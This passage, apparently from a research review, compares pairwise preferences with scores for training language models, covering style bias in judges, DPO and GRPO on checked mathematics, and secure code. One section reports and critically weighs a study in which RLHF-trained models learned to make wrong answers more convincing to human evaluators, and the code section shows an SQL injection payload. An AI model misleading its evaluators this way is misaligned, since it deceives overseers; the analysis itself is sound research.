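|---|---|---|---|
| General | 49.4% | 50.0% | 31.3% |
| Science and mathematics | 62.4% | 56.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | 55.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Languages other than English | 41.9% | 39.1% | 21.7% |
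| All | 49.4% | 49.5% | 31.2% |

These counts are loose because the correctness list includes "complete", "informative" and "understanding", which may not refer to truth, while a justification that names the right capital city might contain no listed word. Annotators who wrote more than twice as much for an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, used correctness words 67.7% of the time. The table still shows that annotators gave clarity as a reason about as often as correctness, even in subjects where most questions have a right answer, but it doesn't show that half of the choices ignored correctness.

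### Confident errors and human annotators

Annotators could instead answer a narrower question, such as whether a response contains a factual error. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well people answer such questions when the tone of the responses changes. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Other versions of the instruction varied the complexity of the language, and a baseline had no such instruction.

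One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, and a second group marked specific kinds of error as present or absent. The instructions asked the second group to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because a change of tone might also change the true number of errors, the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two sets of annotators found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

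| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the opposite. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The 300 answers were spread over five styles, so each of the researchers' rates is based on about 60 answers at most. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could therefore easily be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased.

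Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This doesn't show that tone raised the scores, since better answers may simply sound more confident. In a separate analysis of 900 answers, refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors had a much smaller weight. Another check paired an answer with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked the misplaced answer as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. Their poor general impression of the answer apparently affected how they judged its facts.

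These results are evidence against using pairwise preferences as factual labels, and against other human labels too. The crowdworkers gave each answer its own yes-or-no mark and were still much less likely to notice an error in an assertive answer. They saw two answers on screen at a time, so contrast between them may have contributed, but the narrower question did not remove the effect of tone.

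### Rewriting the losing answer

Much feedback now comes from models instead of people, and the format seems to matter more with model judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared pairwise verdicts with scores from 1 to 7, using four open models as judges, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with 70 and 72 billion. They made answers more assertive, long-winded or flattering, none of which should affect the verdict.

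The first experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. Each judge first compared a pair of answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, with instructions not to change the facts or correct mistakes. For example, one question asks how many people boarded a bus, given how many got on and off at later stops. The right answer is 38, but the chatbot had answered 15, and the assertive version began "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded".

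After the rewriting, the pairwise verdict switched to the former loser in about 35% of cases, while the order of the scores switched in about 9%. The three styles had nearly equal effects. Judge size had no consistent effect, since the larger Llama judge switched more often than the smaller one and the larger Qwen judge switched less often. MT-Bench has no answer key for most questions, so a switch shows only that the judge was inconsistent, and some of the original verdicts may have been wrong.

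A second experiment supplied the missing ground truth. Tripathi and colleagues took 400 prompts with three formatting rules each, such as including a certain keyword or replying in three paragraphs, which a program can check. They told the judges to assess only whether an answer followed these rules. The judges then compared pairs in which both answers followed all three rules, but one had a distracting style. The correct verdict was a tie, and the judges could choose one:

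| Judge | Ties in comparisons | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The last test comes closest to measuring whether style can outweigh truth. The two large judges compared an answer that followed every rule with one that broke one, two or three of them. When the worse answer had ordinary wording, the judges usually identified it in both formats, especially if it broke several rules. When the worse answer was assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply for answers that broke one or two rules, while scoring accuracy hardly changed.

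Tripathi and colleagues also looked for cyclic preferences. Two Llama 3 judges produced them in 10.8% and 7.6% of the cases examined when assessing answers overall. The rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0% when the judges assessed only how well the answers followed instructions. Mixing several qualities in one verdict may therefore cause some of the cycles, but most remained when the judges had a single criterion.

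### Whether scores are more robust or only coarser

The difference in ties could come from rounding. Suppose assertive wording adds 0.1 to a judge's impression of an answer on the seven-point scale, and the judge then reports the nearest whole number. Two equally good answers would get different scores only if the extra 0.1 moved one past a rounding boundary, which would happen about one time in ten. The other 90% of pairs would tie, much as in the table, even though the judge favours the assertive answer every time. Comparing the unrounded impressions directly would reveal the bias in every pair. Rounding would also make switches rarer on MT-Bench.

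Coarse scores can also hide real differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that, in best-of-$N$ sampling, two responses received identical scores 67% of the time and the top score was shared in 99% of cases. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which response was better revealed differences that its separate scores from 0 to 100 had hidden.

The test with broken formatting rules is better evidence that scores aren't merely coarse. A judge that gave nearly everything the same score would have failed it, because the test counts a tie between a compliant and a non-compliant answer as an error. But breaking a formatting rule may lower an answer's score by a whole point, while a single false date in a long biography may not. The result therefore supports scoring for violations the judge can easily see, but it doesn't show that a judge giving scores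 would catch subtle factual errors.

In the same study, Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots, rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked to sound assertive, and ranked all six again. The chatbots with rewritten answers climbed considerably in the pairwise ranking. The ranking from scores changed less, but it may still be a poor guide to quality, because its original bottom three included GPT-4, generally considered the strongest of the six.

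Unstable verdicts do less harm if they are random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined two small OpenAI models whose average scores for paired responses differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Neither difference was statistically significant. In comparisons, the same models still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. If such choices are pure noise, they average out over many comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model gives both responses about the same score. A preference for assertive wording doesn't average out, because it shifts choices in the same direction each time.

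Scores have biases too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats scoring against a rubric as a multiple-choice question, in which the judge picks one of several listed descriptions. It found that a description's position in the list affected the choice for six judges on four datasets. There is also evidence for comparisons. According to *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), earlier work found that model judges agree with human preferences more closely when they compare than when they score. But agreement with people is a doubtful standard for factual questions, given how the crowdworkers treated assertive answers.

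It is not yet known whether scores have the same advantage when people are the judges. Tripathi and colleagues used only model judges, all from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. Hosking and colleagues tested people but not pairwise choices. A direct test would give two groups of people the same answers, with known errors, and ask one group to compare the answers and the other to score each one separately.

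### Reward models when style favours the wrong answer

A reward model can learn these habits from its training pairs, and an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal them. In RewardBench, once the standard test for reward models, the right answers to mathematics problems appeared in a box and the wrong ones after a heading, so a reward model could pick the right answer by its formatting. RM-Bench, a later test, separates correctness from style by giving right and wrong answers in several styles. For its chat questions, a strong model writes a correct answer and its developers insert an error, sometimes by changing a single word.

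Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench on two reward models that they had trained from the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same type of Bradley-Terry loss. One learned from the English part of HelpSteer3 and the other from the part in other languages. The table shows how often each gave a concise right answer a higher score than a wrong one:

| Style of the wrong answer | English data | Other languages |
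|---|---|---|
| Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with headings, bold text and lists | 54.9% | 76.7% |

When the right and wrong answers had the same style, the two reward models were equally accurate. When the wrong answer was longer and better formatted, the model trained on English data did little better than chance. Both models had learned from pairs, so the format can't explain the difference between them, but the training data probably can. The preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones in the three English subsets, and only 4% longer in the multilingual subset. The subsets also differed in their annotators and probably in the difficulty of their prompts, so length may not be the whole explanation. But the comparison suggests that developers can make pairwise training much less sensitive to style by choosing the pairs carefully, as the legal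 study did by evening out the lengths of its answers.

Under the guidelines, length should usually have no direct effect, and annotators should slightly prefer the shorter of two answers that seem tied. Longer answers may have won because they contained more useful information. Under the guidelines for code, however, annotators should consider comments and coding style. Across all the subjects in RM-Bench, a reward model trained only on the code subset identified the right answer 94.0% of the time when style favoured it and 52.2% of the time when style favoured the wrong one.

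Training a policy against the English reward model greatly amplified the preference for length. The policy's average answer on MT-Bench grew from about 1,800 characters to 6,900, while training against the multilingual reward model left the length unchanged. When asked for a short folk tune in a text notation, the policy trained against the English model added a guide to the notation, software suggestions and tips for composers.

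The policy trained with the English reward model also improved more on Arena Hard, where a language model judges answers to 500 difficult user prompts. Its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0, against 69.8 for the policy trained with the multilingual reward model. Neither Arena Hard nor MT-Bench reports correctness separately from style, so these scores don't show how much of the gain came from better content. Some of it may have, since the English reward model was also more accurate on JudgeBench (73.7% against 69.4%), which tests how well reward models distinguish correct from incorrect responses to hard questions.

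### The dispute over models that learn to mislead

If judges can't see some errors, training might teach a model to make its errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, claimed to have found this in an ordinary training setup. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote programs for algorithmic problems, and people had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

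Wen and colleagues trained with three different rewards. After training, people approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although correctness barely improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted these shares of the wrong answers:

| Source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human verdicts on single answers about stories | 41.0% | 65.1% |
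| Reward model trained on pairwise votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passing the two easiest tests of a program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The two reward models for stories led to nearly equal increases, of 24.1 and 23.5 points, although only one had learned from pairs. The programming experiment used no preference data. Its reward was a weak check on a single answer, chosen to imitate evaluators who usually wrote two or three simple tests. The study therefore can't show that pairwise feedback is especially likely to produce misleading answers.

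Its results on stories also face a more basic objection. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 before the model received them. GPT-4o judged that nearly nine in ten of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Because the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

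Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original setup, they also saw the training reward rise while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the prompt. The replication covered only one of the three rewards and had no human evaluators, so it didn't test whether people would have found the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing.

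Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They argued that real judges often lack the time to read a long document and that widely used training software also shortens inputs. They still regard the behaviour as unintended because they neither instructed the model to deceive nor directly rewarded deception. The point about judges' time is a reasonable defence of withholding the story from the reward model, but a weaker defence of withholding most of it from the model that has to answer. The original paper called the setup standard and mentioned neither restriction. The story results are best read as showing what can happen when a model can't find the truth and its judge can't check it. They provide little evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

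This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged denser, less readable programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, and they didn't rerun that experiment. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, as measured by the answer key or the full set of tests. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often.

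## Correct answers in mathematics, learned from pairs and from checks

When a mathematics problem has a known final answer, a short program can mark each solution right or wrong, and confident wording has no effect on the mark. A developer can use the marks directly as rewards or train on pairs of one right and one wrong solution. The labels come from the same checker either way, so they are equally accurate (a later section covers the errors that answer matching makes). Any difference in what the model learns must come from the format, the training method that goes with it, or the age of the samples.

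### The DPO loss constrains only a ratio

Suppose a model has written a right solution $y^+$ and a wrong solution $y^-$ to a problem $x$. The DPO loss for this pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference model. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, rearrange it as

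$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)\,\pi(y^+\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The reference probabilities never change, so training can lower the loss only by making the wrong solution less likely relative to the right one. Take $\beta=1$ and starting probabilities of 0.3 for the right solution and 0.2 for the wrong one. If training moves them to 0.6 and 0.04, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.10. If it moves them to 0.03 and 0.002, the loss is also about 0.10, although the model now writes the right solution only 3% of the time. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss is lowest when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's probability.

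Yin and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. A model with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has zero loss, even though the preferred answer has become less likely and most of the probability is on an answer outside the pair. Supervised fine-tuning on the first answer reaches zero loss only when that answer has a probability of 1. Yin and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is better suited to tasks with verifiable solutions, and they test this on code, which the next section covers.

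The loss permits this outcome but doesn't by itself cause it. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, gradient descent would raise the first answer's score, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged. Starting from probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the first answer's probability could only rise. But in a language model, all answers share the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer less likely also changes the probabilities of others.

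Mathematical pairs are especially prone to this because the two solutions often share many steps. If both begin with "17 × 20 = 340", that opening contributes the same factor to both probabilities and cancels from their ratio, so the loss stays the same if the model becomes less likely to begin that way. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both dropped sharply after DPO, and identifies the similarity between the answers as an important cause. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves a related result for a simplified model that considers only word counts. In that model, DPO shifts probability away from the preferred text and towards texts made up only of the words that most distinguish it from the rejected one.

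*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and separates benign cases from catastrophic ones. Cases are benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the one that loses it. This distinction matters in mathematics because a problem has many correct solutions that differ in wording or method, and a model's accuracy is their combined probability. If the third answer in the example is also right, accuracy rises from 80% to 100%. If it is wrong, accuracy falls from 30% to 20%. *C2-DPO* (2025) reports that the best models usually came from raising the probability of some answers outside the training pairs.

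Nothing in the DPO loss ensures that gains in probability go to correct answers. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) trained a model on the question "11 × 12 = ?" and found that DPO also raised the probability of an answer outside the pair that supervised fine-tuning had already made likely.

Fresh samples drawn during training offer some protection that a dataset collected beforehand can't. If a wrong third answer reaches a probability of 0.8, the current model will write it in most new samples, the checker will mark it wrong, and it will become the rejected answer in the next pairs.

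### The GRPO advantage is relative too

GRPO doesn't train on an answer's mark itself but on its distance from the group's average, the answer's advantage. If the group has $G$ answers and answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, the advantage is

$$A_i=r_i-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j.$$

If one of two sampled answers is right, it gets an advantage of +1/2 and the wrong one gets −1/2. If both are right or both are wrong, the advantages are zero. So with two samples, GRPO learns from exactly the cases in which a developer could form a preference pair.

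Larger groups carry more information. With eight samples, the advantages depend on how many answers are right:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success on a hard problem gets a large positive advantage, and a lone mistake on an easy problem gets a large negative one. A single pair would contain one right and one wrong answer in all three mixed cases, so it wouldn't show whether the model usually solves the problem.

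The pass rate has less influence on the update than the table suggests. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with $k$ right answers, the whole update for a problem is then

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big).$$

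Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in which to move the parameters to make the right answers more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong answers. With eight samples, the factor in front is 0.5 when four answers are right and 0.33 when either one or seven are. The update is therefore a contrast between right and wrong answers, and the factor is the same for a problem the model nearly always fails as for one it nearly always solves. Without the division, the factors are 0.25 and 0.11, but they are still symmetric.

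The DPO gradient contains the same kind of contrast. Differentiating the loss gives a step along $s_+-s_-$ for the two answers in the pair, weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the expression in the large brackets of the DPO loss. The weight starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the model separates the pair. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) show that the GRPO update is an average of such contrasts over every right-wrong pair in the group.

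GRPO and DPO still weight these contrasts differently. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) proves that they aren't equivalent, because in GRPO the weight of a pair depends on the other answers in its group. When rewards are 1 or 0 and are divided by the group's standard deviation, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 2 if half the group is right, but about 3 if only one answer in eight is. In DPO, the gap depends only on the two answers being compared.

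Wrong answers also seem to affect training differently in DPO and GRPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the two halves of each update, the push towards good answers and the push away from bad ones, moved the model towards the answers it gave once fully trained. In offline DPO, the push away from rejected answers at first acted mainly as a restraint, and later steered the model towards its final answers on prompts unlike the training data. In GRPO, the push away from wrong answers partly offset the push towards right ones throughout training, which may keep the model trying alternatives. The experiments used chat preferences for DPO and tool-use problems for GRPO, so the difference may not come from the algorithms alone.

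### Problems that yield no pair

Both formats need at least one right and one wrong answer to the same problem. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ samples include both is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

With eight samples and a pass rate of 5%, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is $1-0.05^8-0.95^8$, or about 34%. About two-thirds of such problems therefore produce neither a pair for DPO nor an update for GRPO. The table gives the share of usable problems for several pass rates. Pass rates of 99%, 95% and 80% give the same shares as 1%, 5% and 20%, respectively.

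| Pass rate | 2 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 32% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | over 99% |

Real datasets contain many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems on which a model with 8 billion parameters had made 64 attempts each. With eight samples per problem, 44% of the problems would give no update. The model had failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7%.

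One response is to discard the unusable problems and sample others until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance, does this at every training step, so the selection changes as the model improves. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model scored 42% before the developers added this filtering and 50% after. They added it last in a series of changes, so the gain might have been different in another order. Filtering also requires more samples, 3.5 times as many in a simulation by Bay and Yearick that used 6,000 artificial problems and no language model.

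Another approach keeps the total number of samples fixed and moves some from easier problems to harder ones. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) found that for more than 28% of the problems in the MATH training set, a model with 3 billion parameters needed at least eight attempts to get its first correct answer. Their method chooses which problem to sample next after each result. In their illustration, ordinary GRPO draws 16 samples, four for each of four problems. The new method stops after two samples on each of the two problems that have produced both a right and a wrong answer, and uses five and seven on the other two. With the same total number of samples, the method improved training across several datasets and models.

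Selecting only usable groups biases the advantages. If the pass rate is 5%, a right answer should have an advantage of 0.95 over that rate. But a usable group of eight contains at least one right answer, so its average is at least 0.125 and the advantage is at most 0.875. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that in usable groups, right answers to hard problems get too little credit on average and wrong answers to easy ones get too small a penalty. When unusable groups are included, the group's average is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate. Yang and colleagues improved results on five mathematics benchmarks by adjusting the weights according to difficulty.

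When trained only on the model's own samples, none of these methods helps with a problem that the model never solves. Standard GRPO uses only those samples. Pairs have a practical advantage here, because a developer can match the model's wrong answer with a correct solution from a textbook or a stronger model and apply the DPO loss unchanged. But supervised fine-tuning could use the same solution without a pair, so the benefit comes more from having the solution than from comparing it with something worse.

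### The same checker with both formats

In the most direct comparison, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with DPO and with GRPO. They took problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and left out proofs and multiple-choice questions. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer, treating equivalent forms such as 2/4 and 1/2 as equal. GRPO's reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For DPO, the researchers picked one of the right answers at random as the chosen answer and one of the wrong ones as the rejected answer. They skipped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, which were roughly half of the total.

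They also varied the age of the samples. Besides online DPO, they ran offline DPO on answers from the starting model, and semi-online DPO, in which they replaced the model that wrote the answers with the current one after every 10 or 100 training steps. The table gives the percentage of right answers on three tests, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
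|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Online DPO scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO on Math500 and 0.7 points lower on AMC23. Both differences were smaller than the standard errors, which were more than 1 point on Math500 and about 5 on AMC23. Offline DPO scored 5 points lower than online DPO on Math500, although both used pairs from the same checker. A reader who saw only the 4.4-point gap between offline DPO and GRPO might have attributed it to the pairs. The results with updates every 100 steps suggest that the samples needn't be completely fresh.

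With checked labels and reasonably fresh samples, the pair format did little harm in this experiment. The comparison covers only one starting model, and the standard errors don't include the variation between training runs. DPO and GRPO also differ in their loss functions, so an advantage of one could have hidden a disadvantage of the other. Most importantly, each pair was built from two separate right-or-wrong marks. The experiment shows that a developer can convert such marks into pairs with little loss, but it doesn't test what happens when a person is asked which of two solutions is better.

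Several more tests suggest that the information a pair omits was worth little here. Lanchantin and colleagues paired every right answer in a group with every wrong one and averaged the losses, but the results hardly changed. Adding the GRPO loss to this version made no substantial difference either. GRPO didn't improve with more than eight answers per problem.

The probability of right answers didn't fall much during online and semi-online DPO. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, as other researchers had done partly to prevent such a fall, didn't help. DPO training often diverged suddenly until the researchers changed an optimizer setting. Keeping the reference model fixed, instead of updating it along with the model, made it more likely that answers would become very short and accuracy would drop.

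### GRPO with two samples

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) kept the GRPO algorithm but compared groups of two samples with groups of 16. With two samples and a checker, GRPO becomes an online method for learning from pairs. It raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one, with the same weight each time, and does nothing when both answers get the same score.

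At a pass rate of 5%, only about 10% of pairs are usable, but eight samples can form four pairs on different problems. These contain 0.38 usable pairs on average, against 0.34 usable groups for a single group of eight. If ties count as zero, the average advantage of a right answer also depends on the pass rate. On a problem the model solves 5% of the time, a right answer has a wrong partner in 95% of cases, so its average advantage is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. On a problem it solves 95% of the time, the average is 0.025. Wu and colleagues prove that, apart from a scaling factor that depends on the pass rate, these averages match the advantages from a very large group.

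In their experiments, groups of two reached 98.1% of the average score of groups of 16, with an eighth of the samples and about a fifth of the training time. This figure flatters the smaller groups, because it includes what the models could do before training. The gains over the starting model vary more. The table shows the average accuracy after training on the MATH dataset:

| Model and test | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Share of the gain kept |
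|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 47.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 98% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 31.8 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 98% |
| DS 1.5B, MATH-500 | 65.1 | 74.4 | 76.0 | 85% |
| DS 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 22.4 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 54% |

For the two Qwen models, the smaller groups worked almost as well as the larger ones. The DS model started out stronger and improved less, and with smaller groups it kept less of that improvement, particularly on the hard competition problems. It also had only an eighth as many samples to learn from, so the format may not be the cause. In a longer run, Wu and colleagues drew new samples whenever two answers tied. Groups of two then outperformed groups of 16 and still took less time.

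Small groups make training noisier. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), runs with two samples per problem fluctuated more than runs with four or eight. Wu and colleagues reply that a developer can put more problems into each batch to keep the total number of samples per update the same.

Adding pairs may improve GRPO. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) kept the usual GRPO loss and added a DPO-style loss on pairs from the same group, without any new labels. Yari and Koto trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Accuracy on GSM8K changed by no more than 0.2 points, but it rose on six harder or unfamiliar tests. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it rose from 45.0% to 47.8% on AMC23 and from 4.2% to 5.8% on AIME 2025, though the AIME gain is only four more right answers in 240 attempts (14 instead of 10). The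 rewards also depended on formatting and on how well the model judged its own confidence, so some pairs may have contrasted two equally correct answers. This could explain why the added loss helped here but not in the experiments at Meta.

Fresh samples matter more in some settings than in others. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge whether programs are correct, another task with checkable answers. At 14 billion parameters, offline DPO came close to the best results with about a fifth of the compute of online GRPO, though GRPO was 5.5 points more accurate on one test set. Training without the wrong answers was a worse choice than DPO, which fits the view that much of the benefit comes from the contrast between right and wrong answers.

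### Pairs from a chat reward model

The experiments at Meta also included an online DPO run on ordinary requests from chatbot users. A reward model built to predict which chat answers people prefer scored the responses, and each pair consisted of the highest-scoring response to a prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, whereas online DPO with checked pairs had raised it to 58.7%. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on checked mathematics first and chat preferences afterwards, accuracy ended at 33.3%, so the second stage had erased the whole gain.

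The run shows that the same algorithm and format can improve a model's mathematics or damage it, depending on what the pairs record. It doesn't show how well a reward model would judge mathematical solutions, because the prompts changed along with the source of the labels. The researchers avoided the damage by mixing both kinds of prompt in every batch, with the checker labelling the mathematics and the reward model labelling the chat. The model trained this way reached 57.3% on Math500 and also improved on the chat benchmarks.

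## Code that passes its tests and code that is secure

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, one check settles whether the answer is right. A program needs at least two checks, one for whether it does its job and one for whether an attacker can abuse it. This Python function looks up a user's number in a database:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
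    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Suppose it has two unit tests. One checks that looking up "alice" returns her number, and the other checks that looking up a name that isn't in the table returns an empty list. The function passes both. But if someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the condition in the query becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, so the function returns every user's number. This attack is called SQL injection because the attacker's text becomes part of the command to the database. The usual fix, `db.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`, sends the name separately, so the database never reads it as a command.

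Tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, and these two cover only what ordinary users do. A test with the name O'Brien would have exposed the flaw by luck, because the apostrophe would have crashed the function.

Suppose another version keeps the original query but first deletes every semicolon from the name. On some databases this stops an attacker from adding a second command, such as one that deletes the table. A careful judge should prefer this version to the original, and a preference pair would record it as the chosen answer. But the attack above contains no semicolon and still works, so the chosen program is still insecure.

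Current models still make such mistakes in real projects. SusVibes is a benchmark of 186 programming tasks from Python projects, with separate tests for function and security. Kadam (2026) reports in *Beyond Passing Tests* that leading coding agents write working but insecure code on about four in ten of these tasks.

### Finding a flaw and finding none

A static analyser reads code without running it and flags known kinds of flaw, such as a query assembled from user input. Its rules usually refer to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. CodeQL, the analyser used in most research on secure code generation, doesn't cover the whole catalogue, and some of its rules are incomplete. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found that it can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. It didn't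 flag one function that ran any shell script the user supplied. They also tried two other analysers and two language models, and no single detector covered every kind of flaw.

Another way to check is to attack the program and watch what happens. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They compared several checkers on programs whose security they knew from a benchmark's own tests:

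| Checker | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, reading the code | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the code | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reading a record of the attack | 99.8% | 23.9% |
| Fixed rules, applied to a record of the attack | 97.4% | 2.3% |

The benchmark supplied the attacks, so the last two rows leave out the hardest part, which is thinking of an attack that works. If nobody tries an input that exposes a flaw, the flaw won't appear in the record.

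All these checks can show that code is insecure but not that it is secure, because a failed attack rules out only that attack. Herley made the same point about security claims in general. Le and colleagues therefore have a separate verdict, "no evidence", for programs on which none of their attacks ran properly. In training, however, they give a program a reward of 0 if a rule detects a violation and 1 otherwise, so a program with a "no evidence" verdict gets the same reward as one that survived every attack. They chose this to avoid penalising good code for false alarms.

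Pairs have the same weakness if the same checker labels them. The "chosen" program is then the one in which the checker found fewer flaws.

### Secure because it does nothing

A program can also avoid vulnerabilities by not doing the task. A version of `find_user` that always returns an empty list never queries the database, so nobody can use it for an injection attack. It also passes one of the two unit tests.

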